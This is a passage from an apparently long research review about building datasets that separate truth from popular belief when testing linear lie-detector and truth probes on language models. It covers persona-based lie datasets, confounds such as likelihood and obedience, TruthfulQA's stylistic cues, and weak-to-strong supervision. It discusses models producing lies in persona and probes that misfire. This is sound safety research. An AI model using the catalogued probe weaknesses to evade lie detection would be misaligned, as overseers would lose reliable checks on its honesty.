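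Farquhar and colleagues note that in the experiment with stated opinions, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, and not what Alice believed. Wording her opinion differently from the answers would help to distinguish these explanations. Farquhar and colleagues still expect other people's beliefs to cause problems for future methods. Features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text, so they reject Burns's hope that there would be only a few truth-like features to choose from.

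*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers a partial fix. Comparing the two versions of a prompt should cancel out Alice's opinion, which is the same in both, unless the model also represents whether the answer agrees with Alice, which differs between them. The method averages the activations of the two versions, groups the prompts by this average, and normalises each group separately. In Mistral-7B, it raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 on prompts with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 on prompts with Alice's opinion. Alice's opinion was also less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and the experiment about companies did not replicate in any of three models.

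This method cannot remove consensus, for the same reason that it preserves truth. One version of each prompt is true and the other false, so the average of the two contains no information about which is true. If people believe one version and reject the other, the average also contains no information about which one they believe. The method also does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. Introducing the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith raised the accuracy of CCS from about 0.66 to 0.76, whether or not the method was applied.

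### Fifteen people who are wrong about the world

Labels prevent a probe from settling on an irrelevant feature such as bananas, but labelled training data can have its own confounds. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for several of these by having Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters with false beliefs. Five are present-day believers, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, including a Party member from *1984*, and five from history, including a medieval physician who makes era-believed statements (false claims that people of the period held true).

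Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and revised most of the questions. It could also change a persona's description, but could not tell the persona what to believe about the facts in question. Each of the three models then answered every question in a short sentence, once as the persona and once as a "helpful assistant". The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona, and one researcher checked the results by hand. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. Sturgeon and colleagues had instead put ready-made statements in the user's message, so they probed claims that the model might never have made itself.

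The prompt is a confound in these responses, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe that only recognised persona prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", would get a perfect score. von Klinski and colleagues therefore built a second version, the shared-persona prefill, which places both answers after the same persona prompt as if the persona had given them. In one copy, the conspiracy theorist says that the government filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set, and in the other, that the landing was real.

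The prefill also reverses several other relationships. In the original responses, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs. After the persona prompt, the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts the persona's beliefs and disobeys the instruction to play the persona. A probe that fails could be following any of these properties, so the researchers built a smaller dataset for each:

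- **Likelihood.** In a quiz, the model earns a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the next question might be whether 11 is a prime number. The false answer was more likely than the true one in all 100 pairs.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so neither answer is disobedient. This dataset also has 100 pairs.
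- **Compliance.** The model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. There are 200 pairs.

### What the probes followed

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. One comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) and reads the activations while the model answers that question about its previous reply. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

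| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts plus instruction-conflicting answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
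| Facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
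| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Most of the earlier probes score well on the original prompts, but several score much lower under the shared persona. Cooney's probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, so it does not seem to struggle with every reply the model did not write in that context.

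In the compliance results, eight of the nine earlier versions scored below chance and seven scored below 0.2, so they usually ranked the false, obedient answer above the true, disobedient one. The exception, the probe trained on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. Its makers had reversed its sign because it worked better that way on their own data. Undoing the reversal would give 0.044, in line with the others. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that truth and obedience are linked because developers train models to be honest, which makes a false answer a kind of disobedience.

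The training data for their new probe breaks this link. Two-thirds of it consists of true and false statements, plain and negated, about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In the rest, following an instruction leads to the wrong answer. For example, the model is told always to answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset includes both replies and labels "Yes" as true, although the model assigns the false reply more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability. A version trained without the chemical symbols did equally well, so the conflicting instructions seem to explain the improvement over the otherwise similar chat-format probe.

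Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The 0.976 under the shared persona is more impressive, and the probe also averaged at least 0.900 under that persona on both Gemma models. It did worst on fictional personas, scoring 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3, possibly because models are trained on so much text about these consistent worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about ours.

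The three tests do not predict performance under the shared persona well. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but 0.171 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other unidentified confounds probably exist. Conversely, the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe scored 0.257 for likelihood and 0.001 for persona belief on the same model, but 0.916 under the shared persona. Cooney had also found that probes that did well on prompted lies lost much of their accuracy on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

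The tests leave at least one confound in place, human consensus. People agree that 7 × 6 is 42, that 7 + 6 is 13 and that 11 is prime, so a probe that tracked only what people believe would score 1.000 on all three.

### Uncorrelated and anti-correlated test sets

In each of the three tests, all of the false answers and none of the true ones have the rival property, so the test set is anti-correlated. In an uncorrelated set, half of the true answers and half of the false ones would have it. Each design can reveal things the other misses.

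Suppose a probe adds 1 to its score when an answer is true and subtracts 1 when it is false, then adds 2 when the answer is obedient and subtracts 2 when it is not. On an anti-correlated set, every true answer scores 1 − 2 = −1 and every false one scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the AUROC is 0. On an uncorrelated set, true answers score 3 or −1 and false ones score 1 or −3. The true answer scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 and could easily be mistaken for moderate success. The anti-correlated set therefore shows much more clearly when the rival dominates.

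AUROC does not show when truth has only slightly more influence than obedience. If a is 2 and r is 1, the AUROC is 1 on both sets, although obedience has half as much influence as truth. On the uncorrelated set, the researcher can measure obedience's influence by comparing obedient and disobedient answers with the same truth value, which differ by 2r. On the anti-correlated set, the researcher can only measure the gap between true and false answers, 2(a − r), and cannot recover a and r separately.

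An anti-correlated set also cannot distinguish a truth probe from one that detects the absence of the rival. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored 0.956 on compliance, which would have seemed excellent if that had been the only test, but it scored just 0.196 on the original prompts. Testing the same probe on statements where truth and the rival agree solves this problem. If these statements match the anti-correlated ones in number, subject and format, truth and the rival are uncorrelated across the combined set.

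The same problem arises in training. If every true answer in the data were disobedient, a probe would learn to detect disobedience. The new probe avoids this because its training data includes both obedient and disobedient true answers. If we count a false reply to "Please state a fact" as disobedient, obedience matches the truth label in two-thirds of the examples and conflicts with it in the rest. A probe for obedience would therefore classify 67% of them correctly, while a probe for truth could classify them all correctly.

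A researcher building a consensus dataset can control for each rival explanation. To control for likelihood, the researcher can compute the log-likelihood of every statement under the model being tested, then choose or reword statements until the averages are similar in all four combinations of truth and belief. To control for role-play and obedience, the researcher can use the same neutral prompt throughout. But fixing one confound can introduce another. In von Klinski and colleagues' quiz, each question comes with the correct "factual assessment", so a probe could score well by detecting whether the reply matches it. The false answer also earns a point, so it is both more likely and better rewarded than the true one.

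### The model's default belief

When a model can play both a flat-earther and an assistant, it is hard to say what the model itself believes. Von Klinski and colleagues resolve this by defining a model's "default belief" as whatever it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked this by asking for five answers to each question, and discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. They count any reply that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if the persona would sincerely believe it.

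Default belief differs from the truth label T because an assistant can be consistently wrong. It also differs from the consensus label C, which describes what a named group of people believes. If an assistant says five times out of five that lightning never strikes the same place twice, its default belief matches a popular saying but not the truth. If it corrects the saying every time, its default belief matches the truth. An assistant that confuses two obscure people with similar names may make an error that nobody shares, and then its default belief matches neither T nor C.

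In von Klinski and colleagues' dataset these differences mostly disappear. They removed every question on which default belief and truth differ, and educated people today also agree with the facts on most of the remaining questions, such as whether the Earth is round. One of the assistant's replies cites "expert consensus" as evidence for the Moon landing. The results are good evidence that the new probe does not simply track the persona's beliefs, but it could be tracking truth, educated modern opinion or what the assistant usually says.

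A consensus dataset should therefore record default belief in a separate column and keep the items the assistant gets wrong. When a probe scores a popular error as true, this column helps researchers judge whether the model has learned the error. If the assistant reliably corrects it, that explanation is much less plausible, and consensus becomes a stronger candidate once researchers have ruled out likelihood.

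## Popular misconceptions

The most common way to separate truth from consensus is to collect false statements that many people believe, such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", together with true statements that correct them. Researchers favour these statements because lists of them are easy to find. But the lists also include the corrections, and language models' training data contains these lists.

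### Three datasets and their labels

The best-known collection of popular misconceptions is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, proverbs and conspiracies. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

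Each question comes with several true and false reference answers and a source, often a Wikipedia page. The answers have truth labels (T): an answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though astrologers accept it. To check the labels, an outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the official label on 7%. For probing, a researcher adds a true or false answer to each question and records the model's activations.

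To build CommonClaim, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, gave GPT-3 openings such as "A weird fact:", collected 20,000 statements, and paid two people to label each one. Marks and Tegmark took their machine-written claims from this dataset. The labeling instructions define a reasonably true statement as one that "a typical adult would find" accurate. They count "The average person sleeps eight hours a day" as true, with a note that it is probably not exactly true. They count the claim that the bumblebee bat is the world's smallest mammal as "neither", because it is not common knowledge.

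CommonClaim therefore has consensus labels (C), which record what the labellers thought typical adults believe. A labeller who followed the instructions would mark a myth as true if most adults believe it. The labels are also noisy, since the two labellers agreed on only 60.5% of the statements and directly contradicted each other on 11.7%. A researcher could still use the collection by checking the statements against reference works and keeping those whose labels differ from the facts. Nobody seems to have published such a dataset.

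Khatun and Brown (2024), in *TruthEval*, sorted 885 statements into six categories, and defined four of them partly by what people believe. Everyone believes the facts, most people reject the conspiracy theories, most people believe the misconceptions although they are false, and the controversies have many people on each side. Controversies have no clear consensus label, and most have no known truth label either, which leaves three categories with both:

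| Category | Statements | T | C, by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 142 | 1 | 1 |
| Conspiracy theories | 263 | 0 | 0 |
| Misconceptions | 102 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that tracked public opinion perfectly would classify 405 of Khatun and Brown's 507 statements (80%) correctly and get all 102 misconceptions wrong. The dataset has no category of true statements that people reject. Khatun and Brown reworded some statements so that each category would have a typical label, which left every misconception false. A probe can therefore classify all the misconceptions correctly by recognising what misconceptions sound like. Khatun and Brown tested a model's answers and did not train probes.

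### What probes learned from TruthfulQA

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA alone, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The probe classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. Another probe, computed as the difference between average activations, fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets, so the model had some relevant information that the probes missed.

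Liu and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned peculiarities of TruthfulQA. One likely peculiarity is that the true answers tend to be unpopular, because the dataset mostly pairs a popular error with its correction. A probe could do well on it by giving popular claims low scores. The same probe would do worse than chance on ordinary facts, where the popular claims are true. An average of 54.4% does not fit a probe that only penalized popularity, but it could fit one that relied on both truth and unpopularity.

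The drop may also come from the kinds of questions in the datasets. Some of the eight contain questions about the most likely ending to a story, or about whether a summary fits a news article. A good truth probe might fail on these because they don't test whether a claim is true of the world.

Liu and colleagues raised average accuracy on the same eight datasets to about 70% by training on 41 datasets at once. Ten examples from each dataset worked roughly as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. Training on many datasets makes the probe less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but it does little to separate truth from consensus, because most of the added datasets contain ordinary questions that people who know the subject answer correctly.

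The results on CommonClaim are harder to interpret. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a supervised probe on Mistral-7B reached 81% accuracy. Unsupervised probes reached about 66% with a plain prompt, and 73 to 79% with an instruction to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths, even without the fictional Professor Smith. But the paper describes CommonClaim as containing many questions designed to trick models with misconceptions, which sounds more like TruthfulQA. If the labels did come from CommonClaim, the 81% measures how often the probe agreed with what labellers thought a typical adult would believe.

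### How models score now

The best model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. Much of that score came from replies such as "I have no comment", which count as true, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. With the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3 was truthful 37% of the time and the largest only 20%, presumably because larger models learned human errors better.

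This pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, was already close to human performance on a two-choice version. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data, and say that some of its official answers are wrong.

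Public leaderboards are no longer very informative about the strongest models. In May 2026 the top score on one of them, llm-stats, was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small IBM model. Developers of frontier models have probably stopped reporting results on a test that no longer distinguishes their models.

A model's high score on TruthfulQA helps to rule out that it has learned the popular errors. But if the model has memorised the questions and their official answers, a probe could succeed by detecting whether a sentence matches an official answer. A researcher using TruthfulQA on a current model should at least reword the questions and check whether the probe's accuracy falls.

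### Famous myths are famously debunked

Much of what people write about knuckle cracking and arthritis is meant to debunk the link between them. TruthfulQA's source for its question on knuckle cracking is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, and Khatun and Brown took 337 of their 885 statements from Wikipedia, including its collections of misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The public may believe the myths in these items, but encyclopedia writers do not. A probe that tracked encyclopedia writers' opinions would therefore match the truth labels every time, so its success on these items would show only that it does not track the general public's beliefs.

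The model may also have a feature for sentences that state well-known myths. Such a feature would help it predict text, because a correction often follows a well-known myth. A probe could combine this feature with one for public opinion and appear to detect truth without using any representation of truth.

Suppose a probe adds 1 if the public believes a statement and subtracts 2 if the statement is a famous myth:

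| Statement | Public belief | Famous myth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction of a myth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Famous myth | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The probe ranks every matched pair correctly, scoring the ordinary truth above the ordinary falsehood and the correction above the myth. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, its overall AUROC is 0.875, counting ties as half. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the probe detects truth, since it works on both ordinary facts and popular errors.

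A probe that detects well-known myths rather than falsehood would give popular errors a score of 1, like ordinary truths, if they aren't well known as myths. It might also give too low a score to true claims that sound like myths, such as the botanical fact that bananas are berries. To test for this problem, a researcher could also search a large body of text for each claim, count how often writers state it and how often they debunk it, and check whether the debunking rate predicts the probe's scores.

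### Clues in the wording

A correction usually differs from a myth in style as well as content. The myth is a bold claim, while the correction is often that nothing happens or that the evidence is weak. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also let a model do well by picking the odd one out, because several of the false options could be paraphrases of each other. The two-answer version removed this clue, and its makers tried to match the answers in length and format where possible.

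Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested how well that worked. They measured six properties of each answer in the 790 pairs of the two-answer version: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, word count, average word length and how often words repeat. They trained a logistic regression on these properties to tell true answers from false ones, keeping both answers to a question together in either the training or the test data.

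The classifier had no access to the questions but was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation was the most useful cue. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when the number of negations was removed, and the AUROC fell to 0.592 when both negation measures were. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model trained on the answers alone reached 83%, although it could have used knowledge of the world as well as style. In some other datasets, style differs much more between correct and incorrect answers. In HaluEval QA, made-up answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and the six properties give an AUROC of 0.973.

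To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues gave each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the dataset's stylistic pattern:

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|

Here Δ is the difference between the true and false answers on one of the six properties, in units of its standard deviation, and β is the classifier's weight on that property. The sum includes only properties on which the pair differs in the same direction as the whole dataset. For example, true answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations on average, so the sum includes negation for a pair whose true answer begins "No", but not for a pair whose false answer contains the extra negation.

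The method removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUROC falls to 0.53 or below. It then puts back any pairs that do not push the AUROC above that limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier had an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUROC of 0.528. Across 14 language models, the rankings on the cleaned and full sets had a correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

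Namjoo and colleagues then measured the effect on probes. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of nine small open models, using all of TruthfulQA, a random 476 pairs or the cleaned 476. They tested these probes on two new sets of 131 pairs. In one, a language model had written the answers naturally. In the other, it had reversed the usual style, so that the false answers were longer, more hedged and more likely to begin with a negation. Averaging the results over the nine models gives these accuracies:

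| Training data | Natural style | Reversed style |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 62.9% | 48.6% |
| Random 476 pairs | 61.4% | 42.9% |
| Cleaned 476 pairs | 60.6% | 58.5% |

The probes trained on the full dataset had learned to rely partly on style. The one for Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.4% on natural answers but 26.7% on reversed ones, so it usually preferred the false answer when that answer was worded like a correction. Cleaning the dataset raised its accuracy on reversed answers to 45.0%, still below chance. Accuracy on the reversed set rose for eight of the nine models, and the increase was statistically significant for five. Training on random subsets did not help, so the improvement came from which pairs were removed, not from the smaller dataset.

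The cleaning targets only these six properties, and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that richer measures of style might reveal more clues. The debunking problem also remains, because every remaining pair still contains a false answer and a correct one from the same benchmark, and matching the number of negations does not change how well known the myths are.

### Old models and missing surveys

Lin and colleagues introduced another confound when they selected their questions. They tried their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then added another 380 without testing them first. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's answers had an average truth score of 0.284 on the unfiltered questions and 0.209 overall, which implies about 0.14 on the filtered ones. GPT-J, a similar model that they didn't use for filtering, scored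 0.287 on the unfiltered questions and, by the same calculation, about 0.24 on the filtered ones.

Both models did worse on the filtered questions, so the filter found errors that they shared. But GPT-3's score fell about three times as much as GPT-J's, which suggests that many of the questions also exploited weaknesses particular to GPT-3. On such questions, an old model assigned the false answer a high probability, but many people don't necessarily believe it. As with any consensus dataset, a researcher therefore needs to measure again how likely the false answers are under the model being studied.

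No one surveyed the public to find out how common these misconceptions are. Lin and colleagues chose questions that "some humans would answer falsely", which could mean 80% of people or 2%. Their questions include whether it is possible to turn into a vampire. The human score of 94% doesn't show how common false beliefs are, because it comes from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access. Khatun and Brown distinguish misconceptions from controversies mainly by the share of people who believe them, but say that measuring this share was beyond the scope of their work. One of their misconceptions is that chocolate speeds up weight loss, and it is not at all obvious that most people believe this.

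Guessing which misconceptions are popular can make a probe look better at detecting truth than it is. If a dataset contains 100 supposedly popular misconceptions but most people believe only 60 of them, a probe that tracks majority opinion perfectly scores 40% against the truth labels instead of 0%, because majority opinion matches the truth on the other 40.

### Errors that are popular but not famous

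A better dataset would use errors that surveys have shown to be common but that few writers debunk. Psychologists have published general-knowledge norms, such as Nelson and Narens's 300 questions from 1980, that record how many people answer each question correctly. Some later norms also list the most common wrong answers. These figures come from open questions, so they do not translate directly into consensus labels. If 40% of people name Sydney as the capital of Australia, 25% say Canberra and 35% don't know, we can't tell how many would accept the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A researcher can use the norms to find candidates, then survey people on the exact statements.

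In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) came closer to the right format by asking people yes–no questions about whether a state's largest city is its capital. Most people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg), though most correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The Philadelphia error is common because the city is large and historically important, not because anyone spreads a myth about it.

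One such error can supply most of a balanced dataset. Pittsburgh is another large city in Pennsylvania, and we can assume for now that most people know it is not the capital. Adding Boston, which is the capital of Massachusetts and which most Americans probably recognise as such, fills all four cells with almost identical sentences:

| | Believed (C = 1) | Disbelieved (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True (T = 1) | Boston is the capital of Massachusetts. Pittsburgh is not the capital of Pennsylvania. | Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania. |
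| False (T = 0) | Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Harrisburg is not the capital of Pennsylvania. | Pittsburgh is the capital of Pennsylvania. Boston is not the capital of Massachusetts. |

Each cell contains one sentence with "not" and one without, so negation predicts neither truth nor consensus. The sentences contain no hedging and are nearly the same length. Unlike TruthfulQA, the set also contains true statements that people believe and false ones that they reject, so a probe cannot succeed by giving popular claims low scores.

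The consensus labels for all eight sentences need their own survey of a named population. Someone who accepts that Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's capital might also accept Harrisburg if asked separately, because people tend to agree with statements they are unsure about. If 55% accept each statement, Harrisburg belongs in the believed column and the design loses its true, unpopular statement. Asking different people about each sentence would prevent one answer from influencing another.

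City size remains a confound. Philadelphia and Boston are both the largest cities in their states, so a probe that detects claims that a large city is a capital could look like a consensus probe. To separate the two, the researcher needs large cities that most people know are not capitals, and small ones that most people know are capitals. Los Angeles and Santa Fe might qualify, if the survey confirms that most people know this about them. Philadelphia also appears in far more text than Harrisburg, so the researcher needs to match likelihoods across the whole dataset.

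State capitals alone cannot provide enough independent evidence, because there are only 50 and all belong to one topic. The same pattern occurs elsewhere, such as with national capitals, where people may choose Sydney over Canberra or Istanbul over Ankara. General-knowledge norms can supply errors on other subjects, each with its own set of matched sentences.

Avoiding famous myths can also create a problem. A model's training data probably includes statements that people wrongly link knuckle cracking with arthritis, so the model can represent that belief. The data may not include any statement that people mistake Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania. In that case, a probe that tracks the model's estimate of public opinion would give the correct answer and look like a truth probe.

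One possible check comes from Prelec and colleagues, who asked each person for an answer and a prediction of how others would answer. Suppose 65% say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%. The method selects this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct here. It works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital often realise that others don't, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

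Researchers can ask the language model the same prediction question and compare its estimate with the survey. The most useful items are those where the model correctly predicts that most people will be wrong, because the model then has both the right answer and the popular one available. If the model predicts that most people will correctly name Harrisburg as Pennsylvania's capital, the item cannot test whether a probe tracks the model's prediction of public opinion rather than the truth.

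Even the best misconception items separate truth only from what the general public believes. Every atlas lists Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, so a probe that tracked what reference-book writers believe would still get all eight sentences right.

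## Questions on which experts and the public disagree

Specialists and the public disagree on many questions besides the well-known misconceptions that encyclopedias debunk. To use these questions, a researcher asks both groups the same ones, takes the truth label T from the specialists' majority answer and the consensus label C from the public's, and selects the questions on which the two differ. The researcher then has a measured percentage for each group and doesn't have to guess what people believe. The weakness of this method is that T records a consensus too, that of the specialists.

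### Surveys of scientists and the public

Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed the American public and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and found significant differences on 13 issues. The samples were large, with 3,748 scientists and 2,002 other adults, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There’s a Big Rift in Opinion Between Americans And Scientists*. But a wide gap in opinion does not always give a disagreeing statement, as three of the questions show:

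| Statement | Scientists who agree | Public who agree | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified foods are safe to eat. | 88% | 37% | 1 | 0 |
| Humans evolved over time. | 98% | 65% | 1 | 1 |
| Scientists should use animals in research. | 89% | 47% | none | 0 |

Only the statement about food can be used to separate truth from consensus. It is true but most people reject it, which makes it the hardest kind of statement to collect, and it does not contain "not". Experts and the public differ by 33 points on evolution, but majorities of both accept it. The question about animals is about values, so it has no truth label.

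The percentages are still useful for the statement about evolution. Both factual statements have the same truth value, and scientists' agreement with them differs by only 10 percentage points, but the public's differs by 28. With a few dozen such statements, a researcher could check which group's percentages better predict a probe's scores.

The scientists in this survey came from every field, so many of them were not experts in food safety. Toxicologists would provide a better T label. Opinions may also have changed since 2015, so a researcher would need to repeat the survey.

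Political leaning is a serious confound for questions like these. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used comments from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about correctness and applied several prompting and probing methods. Nearly all the methods gave predictions that matched political stance better than correctness, including a probe trained on true and false comparisons between numbers, which have nothing to do with politics. A dataset on contested science therefore needs left-leaning and right-leaning statements in all four cells. That should be possible, because scientists in the Pew survey sometimes took the more conservative view and sometimes the more liberal one.

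A wrong answer in a survey may also reflect ignorance instead of a contrary belief. In *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States* (2025), researchers told 782 Americans the scientific answers to basic questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and the participants accepted 95.1% of these answers. People who give up an answer so easily probably never held it firmly. Letting respondents say "I don't know" would help keep questions that people get wrong out of ignorance out of the dataset.

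Experts and the public may understand the same statement differently. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and chatbots interpret general claims from psychology and medicine, and describes their interpretations as misaligned. If the public takes "Exercise improves memory" to mean everyone's memory and scientists take it to mean the average person's, the groups could give different answers without disagreeing about any fact. Wording the statement to specify which is meant would avoid this.

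### GPQA

Hard exam questions separate experts from others more sharply than opinion surveys do. The best-known set is GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the internet and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

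These figures show a large difference in knowledge, but they don't show that non-specialists share a false belief. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the non-specialists' 34% is not much better. Only three non-specialists answered each question. If all three guessed, the chance that at least two would pick the same wrong option is 30/64, or 47%. A researcher who took the most common answer as the consensus would therefore often record a coincidence. The C label would be meaningful if researchers asked perhaps 50 people per question and kept only the questions where most of them chose the same wrong answer.

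The specialists' 65% score also raises doubts about T, because it means they often disagreed with the question's author. GPQA's "Diamond" subset of 198 questions is safer because it keeps questions that specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong.

### Training a model on the weaker group's labels

A capable model trained on lay people's labels might learn their mistakes, or it might give the expert answers anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of lay people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, including the mistakes.

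The larger models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest often closed more than half of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and their own accuracy when trained on correct labels. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues measured how often the larger model and its supervisor gave the same answer, to find out whether the larger model had copied the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes–no questions. A larger model that made no mistakes would agree with it on 70. If the larger model is right on 80 questions and agrees with the supervisor on 84, it must have corrected 13 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes and copied the other 17.

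Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the supervisor disagreed. This reduced copying further and, for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

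These results are encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than those of smaller models, because language models learn to predict only the human ones during their original training.

Two of their experiments support this concern. In one, they trained linear probes on a model's activations for science questions. The supervisor probe could use only some of the activations, while the student probe could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, but it did much better when the errors were random and equally frequent. In the other, every prompt included the supervisor's answer as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

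Lay errors on these questions look predictable. Someone who wrongly thinks that genetically modified food is unsafe will give the same answer tomorrow, and so will millions of others, so collecting more labels from the same population doesn't help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a similar result in its own mathematical setting, where training on a biased supervisor's labels does not converge on the correct answer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits of this kind of training to the quality of the supervisor, and reports that long training makes the student model fit the supervisor's errors.

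*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a more hopeful explanation, attributing the student's gains to knowledge that the supervisor lacks. If so, lay labels would work best where a model knows a lot that lay people don't. Burns and colleagues suggested a direct test, in which third-grade children would supply the labels. A researcher could run a similar test with a consensus dataset by training a probe on lay labels, then measuring how often it gives the lay answer on questions that lay people got wrong.

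### Vocabulary, difficulty and prestige

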